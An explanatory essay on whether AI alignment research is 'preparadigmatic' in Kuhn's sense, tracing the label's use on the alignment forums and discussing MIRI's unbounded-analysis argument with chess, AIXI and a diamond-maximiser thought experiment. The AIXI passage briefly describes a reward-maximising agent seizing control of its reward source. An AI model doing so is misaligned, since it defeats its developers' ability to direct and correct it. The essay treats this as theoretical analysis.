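# The claim that AI alignment is preparadigmatic: its origins and its uses

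## What does it mean to call a research field preparadigmatic?

A research field is preparadigmatic when its researchers have no common set of concepts, solved problems and standards, so rival schools each start from their own foundations. Many AI alignment researchers describe their field this way. They study how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing in their goals line by line, and training can reward behaviour that only resembles what the developers wanted.

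The people who work on alignment are scattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began working on the problem in the 2000s, long before systems like today's existed, mainly using mathematics and philosophy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models have alignment teams. Academics, mostly in computer science, also work on the problem, as do independent researchers who live on grants. Much of their argument about the state of the field has taken place on three websites, the alignment forums: LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical posts; and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited money and time.

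### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

The vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, spent the 1958–59 academic year among social scientists and was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, but they seldom argued about them in their daily work. He attributed the difference to what he called paradigms, "universally recognized scientific achievements" that give a community its model problems and solutions for a time. A paradigm must be striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry met both conditions.

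Kuhn's example of a field without a paradigm was optics before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. Some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought the medium interacted with something the eye sent out. Each school gave most weight to the phenomena its own theory explained best, and either added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Because the writers shared no common body of belief, each had to rebuild the field from its foundations. Each could also choose his experiments more or less freely, because there was no standard set that everyone had to explain. They wrote their books as much to answer rival schools as to describe nature. Kuhn insisted that these men were scientists and that they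 made real discoveries, which Newton later used, but he thought the sum of their work was "something less than science".

The study of electricity gives a clearer example of how such a period ends. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group started from attraction and friction and treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. The fluid theorists could hardly explain the known facts of attraction and repulsion, but their theory gave several of them the idea of bottling the fluid. This led at least two people to independently develop the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge, in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked. His explanation was the most effective argument in winning the field over to his theory,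 although the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. In Kuhn's view, a first paradigm has to seem better than its competitors, but it never explains everything. Once electricians had accepted Franklin's theory, they stopped arguing about first principles and moved on to narrower and more exact experiments, and the profession excluded the few who held out.

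Once a field has a paradigm, research within it becomes what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. A puzzle in his sense has an assured solution and rules for what counts as one. A problem can be important without being a puzzle, and Kuhn's examples were a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, which may have no solution. Scientists may keep the rules for a long time even when they have trouble solving a problem with them. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at small distances. The profession kept the law, and in 1750 one of its members worked out how to apply it successfully.

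An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations scientists draw from their paradigm. They solve most anomalies by ordinary means or set them aside. But if an anomaly in an important area resists solution for long enough, more of the field's leading scientists work on it, and each adjusts the theory in a different way, until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Kuhn called this a crisis. He remarked that research during a crisis looks much like research before the first paradigm, except that the disagreement is narrower and more clearly defined. A crisis may end with the old methods solving the problem after all, with scientists leaving it to a later generation, or with a new paradigm replacing the old one in whole or in part, which is a scientific revolution. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn softened his account, allowing that a crisis usually comes before a revolution but need not.

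### Two senses of "paradigm"

Readers of the first edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had trouble with the word "paradigm", and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-two uses of it. Kuhn replied in the postscript that most of the variety came from loose style, and that two meanings remained.

In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its beliefs, values and techniques. Kuhn now proposed to call this a disciplinary matrix. It includes laws in symbolic form, models (gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, for instance) and values such as accuracy in prediction. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one part of that matrix, the exemplar, which is a concrete solved problem that the community uses as a guide for further work. Kuhn thought the narrow sense was the deeper of the two and the less understood.

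His reason came from how people learn a science. Physics students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly, but cannot solve the problems at the end. They know Newton's second law, f = ma, but the formula is only a sketch, and its form changes with the problem. For a falling body it becomes mg = m·d²s/dt², for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt², and for a gyroscope it is even harder to recognise. Students get unstuck when they see that a new problem is like one they have already met. They learn to see this by working through examples, and no rule they could have memorised would replace that ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists use an exemplar to find new puzzles, to work out how to attack them, and as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

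In the 1962 preface, Kuhn called his contrast between the periods before and after a paradigm much too schematic, since each early school worked with "something much like a paradigm". He went further in the 1969 postscript, where he said that all scientific communities, including the early schools, have paradigms in the wide sense, and that what changes when a field matures is the kind of paradigm its members have. The mature kind identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever enough researcher of success. "Preparadigmatic" is therefore misleading if taken literally. The label can still apply to a field that contains a group with its own methods and assumptions, because the optical schools had those too.

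Kuhn added that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners and only then to a subject, and that such a group might have a hundred members or fewer. A field as broad as alignment could therefore contain one or two mature specialties while remaining divided as a whole. The members of a mature group also do not have to agree about everything. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared and successfully used Dalton's laws of how elements combine by weight, but disagreed fiercely about whether atoms existed.

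### Five tests for a field

Kuhn left no checklist. His account does yield five tests, though, that one can put to a field of research.

1. Are there agreed problems? A common subject is not enough, since every optical writer before Newton wrote about light. Researchers have to agree on which questions to attack, and have grounds to expect that the questions have answers.
2. Are there exemplars, solved problems that people in different groups recognise as solved and on which they model their next piece of work?
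3. Are there agreed standards of success? Kuhn found that early periods are full of deep debates about legitimate methods and solutions, and that these debates do more to define the schools than to reconcile them. A field passes if one group's solution also counts as a solution for the others.
4. Do results accumulate? Any school makes progress by its own lights, as Kuhn granted even of theologians. Before a field matures, evidence of progress is hard to find anywhere except inside the schools, so what counts is whether one group starts from where another left off.
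5. Do newcomers share a training? Students of the natural sciences learned mostly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work, Kuhn wrote, whereas students of philosophy or the social sciences met competing answers from the start and had to judge between them.

A shared exemplar is the strongest evidence that a field has a paradigm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of Kuhn's argument, a field reaches consensus on one impressive solution, and this brings agreement on theory, method and instruments. Training is weaker evidence, because a single school within a divided field can also train its recruits thoroughly. Specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum are weaker still. They used to arrive with a first paradigm, but Kuhn noted that by his own day they had acquired a prestige of their own. A field can now have all of them without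 agreeing on theory, method and instruments.

Historians and philosophers dispute how accurately Kuhn's pattern describes the history of science. Kuhn himself made exceptions for mathematics and astronomy, which had firm paradigms before recorded history, and for biochemistry, which grew out of already mature specialties and so never went through a period of rival schools. He meant the pattern for the natural sciences, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and did not claim to find it in sociology or anthropology. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected in 1970 that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn's alternation of calm and revolution allows. The discovery of DNA's structure also fits the pattern poorly, because it transformed biology without following a crisis or overturning an earlier paradigm.

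These objections apply mostly to Kuhn's account of the later stages, normal science and revolutions, and less to his account of the early one. The "pre" in "preparadigmatic" is also open to doubt, because it suggests that a paradigm is coming, and Kuhn did not think that every field gets one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in later work that parts of social science could not sustain long periods of puzzle-solving, partly because societies, unlike the heavens, keep changing. So a field may fail all five tests without being on its way to a paradigm.

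### What alignment researchers mean by it

In alignment the word covers at least four different claims, and people who use it do not always say which they are making. (Whether any of them is faithful to Kuhn is a separate dispute.)

One claim is about concepts. Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, agents and reasoning are. Its short explanation *Pre-paradigmatic* says that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. It also says that researchers generally agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which the field is seeking a paradigm, and this is why Dovetail frames many of its projects as a search for definitions. On this reading, alignment passes the test of agreed problems, at least loosely.

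Other people mean that the field lacks shared standards for judging progress. Two researchers may use the same terms, interpret an experiment the same way, and still disagree about whether it counts as progress, because one cares about today's models and the other about systems much more capable than people. To resolve this, they would need a test of success that both accepted in advance.

Someone can also accept that alignment researchers have working methods, even model results, and still call the field preparadigmatic because they expect those methods to fail on more capable systems. They are claiming that no *adequate* paradigm exists. The five tests cannot settle this forecast, since they measure agreement and a community can agree on something that later fails. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was a paradigm by any of Kuhn's criteria, and astronomers later abandoned it.

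In its mildest sense, "preparadigmatic" means only that a field is young. Alignment is young, but that does little to predict how soon its researchers will agree on foundations. Students of light went from antiquity to the late seventeenth century without settling on a common view, while students of electricity were still divided into schools in 1740 but could take the foundations of their subject for granted by 1780.

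## When did alignment researchers begin to describe their field this way?

Alignment researchers were calling their field preparadigmatic by 2019 at the latest, though it is not clear who did so first. One example from that year uses the word in passing, as if readers already knew it, and much of the early discussion seems to have happened in conversation. By 2022, writers on the alignment forums were telling newcomers as fact that the field was preparadigmatic.

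### Before 2019

Several people had made similar claims earlier, mostly about subjects other than alignment. In a 2011 book manuscript, Daniel Burfoot called AI itself a field without a paradigm. His complaint was broader than the one alignment researchers later made, and neither implies the other. For example, AI developers could agree on how to train their systems while alignment researchers still disagreed about what might go wrong.

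MIRI's 2014 technical research agenda, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, was closer to the later claim. They treated alignment as a problem that was not yet well understood, partly because nobody could say how to solve it even with unlimited computing power. In their introduction, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum announcement *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they expected that, barring catastrophe, AI research would one day produce agents that match or exceed people in general intelligence, and probably later systems smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. They were therefore asking how to align machines that nobody had built or knew how to build. That alone would explain much of the poor understanding, whether or not the field had adequate concepts.

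The word "pre-paradigmatic" was in use by 2017 in the neighbouring field of AI policy and strategy. According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Disentanglement research*, Carrick Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" in a September 2017 post about careers in that field. He meant the work of sorting out ideas in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, one where "the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined", and he gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of someone good at it. Flynn was writing about how governments and other institutions should handle advanced AI, not about the technical problem of alignment. But many of the same people read about both, and alignment researchers later used the word as he had, to mark out a kind of work that suits a particular kind of person.

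In 2018 a machine-learning researcher used the same vocabulary for a different argument, in an essay about what they called a paradigmatic gap. The essay was prompted by a workshop on technical AI safety organised by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research. Many safety researchers worked on problems in the machine learning of the day, such as how to specify rewards for a learning system, and expected their solutions to carry over to far more capable systems. The researcher questioned this expectation with an example from the 1890s, when New York had more than a hundred thousand horses and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner of the time would have worked on removing the waste. Cars then replaced horses, which ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, problems that no planner in the horse era could have prepared for.

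Machine learning might change in the same way. The researcher listed current methods that might be obsolete within decades, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), and gradient-based learning (in which training adjusts a network in many small steps). If these fell out of use, some of the safety problems people were working on would disappear. Even a problem that remained might need a new solution. Pedestrians needed protection from runaway horses and now need it from cars, but airbags and stop lights are nothing like the remedies for runaway horses.

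In a footnote, the researcher says that the essay is only about tools and procedures, not Kuhn's paradigms. The essay assumes that AI research has a fairly fixed paradigm and considers what happens when that changes, which is nearly the reverse of the later complaint about alignment. Part of the forecast came true within about five years, as much alignment research moved from small reinforcement-learning environments to large language models, although it still used gradient-based learning. Several readers of a draft replied that safety research might survive a change of technology. The researcher accepted this for the most philosophical parts but doubted it for the rest, which is an argument for conceptual research whether or not alignment has a paradigm.

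Meanwhile, MIRI was using the term "deconfusion" to mean getting clear enough about a subject to think about it without constantly lapsing into nonsense. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained why the organisation valued deconfusion so highly. People later conflated deconfusion with the search for a paradigm. A summary of one 2021 essay, for instance, said the reason not to choose a paradigm was that the field was not yet deconfused enough. But deconfusion concerns how clearly individuals think, not whether a community shares a paradigm. People in a small group can agree while they are all confused, or think clearly and still belong to schools that disagree.

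By 2019 people were calling alignment preparadigmatic, and the word came up in an argument about grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, including those from AI. The fund's *August 2019* (2019), a grant announcement, gives August 31 as the payout date for $415,697 to 13 recipients. In the comments, under the heading *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, someone asked why most of the independent safety researchers who had won grants had little or no presence online. The questioner would rather have funded people who wrote good posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five of them.

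One of the five answered, and was sceptical of funded researchers who published nothing, unless they had done good alignment research before. The commenter gave some weight to good technical research in another field, but thought "the pre-paradigmatic nature of Alignment research" made alignment different enough that the best people in one field might not be the best in the other. The commenter also thought informal posts were still an adequate way to share results, because the community had fewer than a hundred members and had not yet specialised.

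The commenter neither explained the word nor defended it, and nobody seems to have asked for an explanation. This suggests that readers already knew it, so the usage had begun by 2019 and probably earlier. Even this early, the word was used as a reason to discount someone's record in other sciences when deciding whom to pay.

### The 2021 case against a single paradigm

The fullest early discussion was a 2021 LessWrong essay in which an alignment researcher described what the field lacked and argued against the obvious remedy.

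The essay begins with a reader who opens a new post on the Alignment Forum and wonders how it fits with everything else. The best clues are usually the author's name and a few keywords, which place the post in one of several schools, such as MIRI's or Paul Christiano's. Christiano is known for proposals in which people use AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems. In complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires, a reader does not need the author's name because results come in a few standard types. A lower bound shows that no method can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of work, and a completeness result shows that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Anyone with the basic training can see what such a result contributes. The researcher concluded that complexity theory is paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense and alignment is not.

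This is a good practical test because it checks for common standards and common training at once. But complexity theory is an unusually orderly subject to compare with, since it is a branch of mathematics, which is one of Kuhn's exceptions. Many working sciences would also look untidy compared with it.

Several people had concluded that alignment should be made paradigmatic. The researcher agreed that the field needed paradigms but objected to looking for just one. The researcher also considered two forms a single paradigm could take.

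A paradigm for alignment might be a theory of some fundamental idea, and the favourite candidate was agency, meaning whatever makes something an agent with goals. Paradigms have often taken this form. Physicists had theories of electricity, and computer scientists have the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) can compute anything that any physical process can, so they can study computation by studying what Turing machines can do. But alignment is a search for the solution to a particular problem, rather than the study of a phenomenon or an abstraction. A complete understanding of agency might make that solution obvious, but a field's first paradigm is usually poorly suited to the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and moving from one paradigm to the next takes decades at best. If powerful AI might arrive sooner, the researcher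 thought, the field should not rely entirely on such a theory.

The single paradigm might instead be a fixed statement of the problem, with everyone adopting the same assumptions about what future AI systems will be like and what people want from them. Researchers could then start on definite puzzles immediately. But they would risk making steady progress on the wrong problem, because in 2021 nobody knew enough to choose the assumptions, especially those about what people want.

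The essay's own proposal reduces alignment to the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" and leaves both "AIs" and "well-behaved" to be defined. Some researchers work on what "AIs" should refer to, for example by forecasting which systems people will build. Others work on what "well-behaved" should mean. Others work out the implications of existing definitions, which aren't all obvious. Still others choose a definition of each term and try to solve the resulting problem.

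The essay gives two examples. In the first, "AIs" are deep reinforcement-learning systems and "well-behaved" means acting in line with what people's behaviour reveals about their wishes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved that, in this case, the same actions fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the right one. In the second, "AIs" are agents that form part of the world they reason about, and "well-behaved" means dealing sensibly with mathematical questions they have not yet settled. MIRI's logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, are a candidate solution. Someone who rejects the assumptions in either example can still see what the result establishes if they hold, so results could accumulate before the schools agreed on foundations.

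The researcher did not claim that everything would fit the scheme. John Wentworth's work on abstraction, for example, was too general for any one category. The researcher also planned to test the scheme by using it to review forum posts with two colleagues, including some they had picked because they fitted badly. A commenter pointed out that this was a fairly soft test, because it depended on the reviewers' own sense of whether the scheme had helped them.

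The same commenter asked who had been calling for a paradigm, and wanted links. The researcher had none, having met the idea only in personal conversation, and did not want to name people for things they had said on a call. This limits how far anyone can trust a chronology built from writing, because a claim that spreads in conversation leaves few written traces, and the first of them appear late.

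The commenter also thought that a field can be more or less paradigmatic, so the essay was an attempt to make alignment more so. The researcher agreed, and admitted that an earlier draft had argued for that. They disagreed more about what anyone should do differently. The commenter said that people had already written several works that might become a paradigm, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that nobody seemed too attached to any of them. The researcher answered that treating these works as rival paradigms caused the confusion. Each one combines assumptions about AI systems with assumptions about good behaviour, and separating the two would show where the works really disagree.

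### From premise to teaching material

Both sides in that exchange accepted that alignment lacked a paradigm, and argued about what this implied. Wentworth's career guide of the same year also based its advice to independent researchers on the view that the field was preparadigmatic.

In 2022 another researcher went further and wrote a sequence of posts to try to find a paradigm for AGI safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do.) The researcher started from the goals of effective altruism, because funders from that movement paid for much of the research. Effective altruists want the best possible outcomes for as long as possible. AGI might help to end poverty and disease, but it might also destroy humanity and, with it, the long-term future. The researcher concluded that the field should adopt whichever theoretical frameworks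 yield the proposals most likely to reduce that risk.

This gives everyone who accepts the premises a standard for choosing among frameworks. It does not supply an exemplar of the kind that Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar gave electricians. The sequence also showed how much about the goal was still open. It distinguished aligning an AI system with the people who control it from aligning it with humanity as a whole. Its author found the second hard even to imagine, since people disagree about what they value. The author also guessed that about 90 per cent of the field's attention went to avoiding the worst outcomes and 10 per cent to securing the best, and thought this balance was wrong but did not know the right one.

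A comment on the sequence contains some of the better evidence on how the label spread. An alignment researcher from outside effective altruism, who said he met the label almost only on the forums, recalled less talk of this kind there "a few years back", though he allowed that this might just have been his impression. He also said he saw the same story in the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that brought many people into the field. One reader's memory is weaker evidence than a count of posts, but it agrees with the other evidence, which consists of a passing remark in 2019 followed by whole essays in 2021 and 2022.

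By 2022, the label was settled enough that a guide for newcomers listed it among the field's assumptions without arguing for it. The guide's author had found forum posts confusing at first because they left so much background unstated, and wrote down the assumptions that would have helped, including that AI safety is a preparadigmatic field. The guide takes its definition of the term from the American Psychological Association and explains that alignment researchers have no universally accepted description of the problem, let alone of the solution. It adds that some people prefer "non-paradigmatic", because the field may never settle on one paradigm, and that the variety of approaches may be an advantage, since different researchers will work on different ways that things could go wrong.

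The guide then sorts alignment research into several "paradigms". One, from before the rise of deep learning, centered on an AI program that improves its own source code and was associated with MIRI's mathematical work. Another was based on the assumption that AGI could come from scaling up existing machine learning without fundamentally new insights. A more recent one drew on neuroscience and evolutionary biology. A newcomer could read in the same few pages that the field had no paradigm and that it had several. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kuhn used the word in two senses. But the guide does not distinguish them, and a reader who didn't already know them would probably take "paradigm" to mean something like "agenda".

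Around the same time, a graduate student in the philosophy of science posted several pieces on the Effective Altruism Forum that drew on Kuhn's book to argue for the label. In the longest, a seminar paper, the student proposed that alignment must reach the stage of normal science before anyone can solve it, and gave three signs that it had not. First, researchers could not narrow down the directions worth pursuing. The student counted three main ones as of 2022, with no agreement on which was most likely to succeed. Second, researchers were confused about fundamentals. Third, they lacked the institutions of a mature discipline, such as specialist journals, regular conferences and professorships, although about 400 people worldwide were working on AI safety.

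The disagreement over directions is the most persuasive of these signs. The evidence of confusion is weak because it rests largely on Wentworth's statement that his research plan began by sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency". One person's plan doesn't show what the rest of the field thinks, and a team testing language models might not need to settle what agency is. The missing institutions are weak evidence either way, since institutions and paradigms no longer go together.

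The student also compared alignment with alchemy. Alchemists shared large aims, such as turning base metals into gold, but were deeply confused about how to achieve them and how likely they were to succeed. Chemistry grew out of their work, and the student wondered whether alignment needed its own phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought burning materials released. A wrong theory can still organise a field well enough for someone to discover the right one. The comparison was partly a reply to a claim that alignment resembles archaeology and other historical sciences. The student argued that if this were true, either alignment already had a paradigm or archaeology was not a mature science. Archaeologists, however, broadly agree on how to study their subject.

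In another of these posts, the student wrote that they had once been very confident that alignment is preparadigmatic. They had become less confident because it seemed to them that science has always been more conceptual than people assume, with theory usually coming first. If that is right, alignment's heavy reliance on argument does not by itself show that the field is immature.

The 2019 commenter assumed that alignment was preparadigmatic before anyone had published much of a case for the claim, and the most careful case appeared at about the time when newcomers were already learning it as fact. Over these years, most people who used the word seem to have picked it up from one another rather than from Kuhn. In *Conversation about paradigms*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant observed that people called alignment preparadigmatic but did not appear to share a precise idea of what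 that meant, and that most did not seem to have read Kuhn. This participant had once wanted the field to become paradigmatic, but now preferred that it get good at building a paradigm, noticing when it fails and replacing it. The other participant doubted that anyone could steer a field in this way.

*Disagreements about Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reported that people there used the phrase a lot. The post took the phrase to imply that the disagreements about foundations would eventually clear up, though the label does not guarantee this. It did not expect anyone to dispute that they had yet to do so, and went on to suggest remedies, such as stating the assumptions behind each framework more clearly and holding conferences about them.

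### Outside the forums

Academic writers usually introduced the same problems differently. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) called AGI safety an "emerging field" in which researchers had identified a significant number of problems, then listed those problems and surveyed recent work on solving them. A reader would gather that the field was young and had many problems left to solve, but would not necessarily suspect that its foundations were in dispute.

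In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which set out what they saw as the most promising areas of research. They wrote it for academics, many of whom, in Hendrycks's view, would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the risk of human extinction. In 2022 he and a co-author covered many of the same areas for readers on the forums, this time emphasizing that risk. Machine-learning researchers already knew some of these areas, such as adversarial robustness (making systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs), and had methods for working on them before anyone described them as part of alignment.

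*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023) tells the history of research on existential risk from AI. Its title calls the field an academic discipline, at a time when people on the forums were still teaching newcomers that it had no paradigm. Both descriptions can be true, because an academic discipline can exist without the agreement that Kuhn thought a paradigm required. A list of open problems is also compatible with calling the field preparadigmatic, since researchers can think problems are worth solving without agreeing on what would count as a solution. The academic literature is therefore good evidence that people didn't need Kuhn to introduce the field, but much weaker evidence that academics would have rejected the label if asked.

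Even on the forums, some readers thought the label fit only part of the field. In the discussion of the 2022 sequence, one suggested that interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and work on biased training data were already paradigmatic, and that the label fit MIRI's research and Christiano's proposals. If so, whether alignment as a whole was preparadigmatic depended on how much of the work was of each kind, and that balance was about to change as researchers ran more experiments on language models.

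It is harder to say how widely people still use the word. Dovetail says that people often describe agent foundations, and AI alignment more generally, as preparadigmatic, but its explanation is undated. Dovetail also works in the part of alignment furthest from experiment. The word has clearly survived there, but that is little evidence of whether the much larger number of researchers who were running experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 would have described their own work the same way.

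## Does the lack of a solution with unlimited computing power show that the concepts are confused?

If nobody could solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, something other than computing power is missing, but it isn't necessarily a clear concept. A field can also have a paradigm while people still dispute its basic concepts.

The argument comes from MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, gives it in *Unbounded analysis*, a page he wrote about a decade ago. Unbounded analysis means working out what a program would do on a computer far more powerful than any that could physically exist. Someone who can describe a program that would solve a problem on such a machine has an unbounded solution, even if no real machine could ever run it. MIRI's 2014 agenda had already relied on this idea. As numbered steps, the argument runs:

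1. Anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about the structure of the problem.
2. Nobody can say how to build a beneficial AI with unlimited computing power.
3. So researchers are confused about the basic concepts of alignment.
4. So alignment has no paradigm.
5. So foundational work should come first.

Yudkowsky argues for the first three steps and gives reasons to favour the kind of work described in the fifth. He does not mention paradigms, so the fourth step is a reconstruction of how people get from his argument to the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic. For instance, the philosophy student who wrote about the field in 2022 counted confusion about fundamentals as one of the signs that it was preparadigmatic.

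### From Poe to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that there must be a person inside it, but part of his case was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do anything. In the passage that ExplorePAHistory reproduces, Poe therefore sees "no analogy whatever" between the chess player and Charles Babbage's calculating machine.

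In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play chess perfectly. He treated the game as a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move leading to a new position. Every branch ends eventually, because a game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if White has lost, and then works backwards. A position where White is to move takes the highest value among the positions one move ahead, and a position where Black is to move takes the lowest.

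Suppose White has only two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, one reply leads to a win for White and the other to a draw. Black will choose the draw, so A is worth 0. After B, one reply leads to a win for White and the other to a loss, so B is worth −1. White should play A. If the machine does this for the whole tree, it plays perfectly. Poe's point about the opponent's free will no longer matters, because the machine has already worked out what to do about every reply and doesn't have to predict which one Black will choose.

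No real computer can search the whole tree. The Spectator's *It's a knockout* explains Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 900 possibilities, or roughly 1,000. Over forty pairs of moves, that makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Shannon therefore described imperfect programs that look only some moves ahead and estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces.

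It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of these ideas was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. In the example above, once the program has found that A is worth a draw and that one reply to B makes it lose, it can ignore the other reply.

Yudkowsky concludes that a solution that assumes unlimited computing power can still leave decades of work, but that someone without one is in a worse position. Poe could not have started writing a chess program, because he had no concept of searching a tree of moves. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had an easier time mainly because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had by then worked out what computation is. They did this mathematically, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

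Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because its rules define a win exactly. Everyone who knew the rules in 1836 knew what a chess player was trying to achieve and lacked only a method. In alignment, much of the difficulty is in saying what would count as a good result. So if nobody can write the ideal program, they might lack a method, as Poe did, or they might lack an exact goal to give the program.

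### AIXI and the diamond problem

The closest thing to Shannon's exhaustive search for AI in general is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that receives observations and numerical rewards and chooses actions. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

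The expression in braces after each max or Σ shows what it ranges over. The symbols mean the following:

- aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that come after it, and m is the last step the agent plans for.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is a computer program, which serves as a hypothesis about how the environment works. U is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly these observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen therefore drop out.
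- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one.

The alternating max and Σ resemble Shannon's tree. Each max picks the best action, and each Σ adds up the possible consequences according to their weight. Shannon instead assumed the opponent would find the worst one. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but a large enough one could run a version limited to programs of a certain maximum length and running time.

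The formula fully specifies an agent that maximises reward, but not what the reward should stand for. To AIXI, r is a number that arrives from outside. If people give it high numbers for good behaviour, it learns how to get high numbers, and behaving well is only one way to do that. AIXI would take control of the source of the rewards if it could. Yudkowsky saw AIXI as a turning point in alignment theory because critics could say exactly how a completely specified design would go wrong, and its defenders couldn't reply that they had meant something else.

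AIXI also stands outside the world it reasons about and affects that world only through its actions. It cannot represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head. According to Yudkowsky, once the agent is part of its environment, nobody has a solution that works with unlimited computing power, even for maximising reward.

In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2015), explains that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were much easier. He tries to show that something is missing even when the goal is simple. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and robotic factories, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program would have to model the world, predict the results of its plans and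 choose the plan that leads to the most diamond.

Soares argued that nobody knew how to write even the first part. AIXI uses the rewards that each hypothesis predicts, without examining the hypothesis's internal structure. A diamond-making program would have to identify the carbon atoms in its model, and keep identifying them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and again after it learned quantum mechanics. This problem is better evidence of confusion than the failure to specify a beneficial AI, because it doesn't involve disagreements about values.

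The AI researcher Kaj Sotala questioned whether the diamond problem was real. He suspected that it came from imagining an AI like AIXI, with one true model of the world that replaces every higher-level description. A system with limited resources would instead keep several models and switch between them. Its developers would need to ensure that "carbon atom" in one model matched the right arrangement of particles in another. Sotala expected them to solve this as an ordinary part of building capable AI, mostly by experiment. Soares had said that extra computing power could not make a problem harder, since one can always leave it unused. Sotala replied that assuming unlimited computing power can still misdirect people's attention. If he was right, the diamond problem arose partly from that assumption.

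### Cannonballs and rockets

On 31 December 2015, Soares explained the same idea with an analogy in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. He asked readers to imagine a civilisation that had learned to fly before it had calculus or celestial mechanics, and now wanted to land people on the Moon. Its engineers would be busy stopping rockets from exploding, but someone would also have to work out where a rocket would go. If that was too hard, they could start with the simpler question of what angle and speed would put a cannonball into a stable orbit if the Earth were a perfect sphere without an atmosphere.

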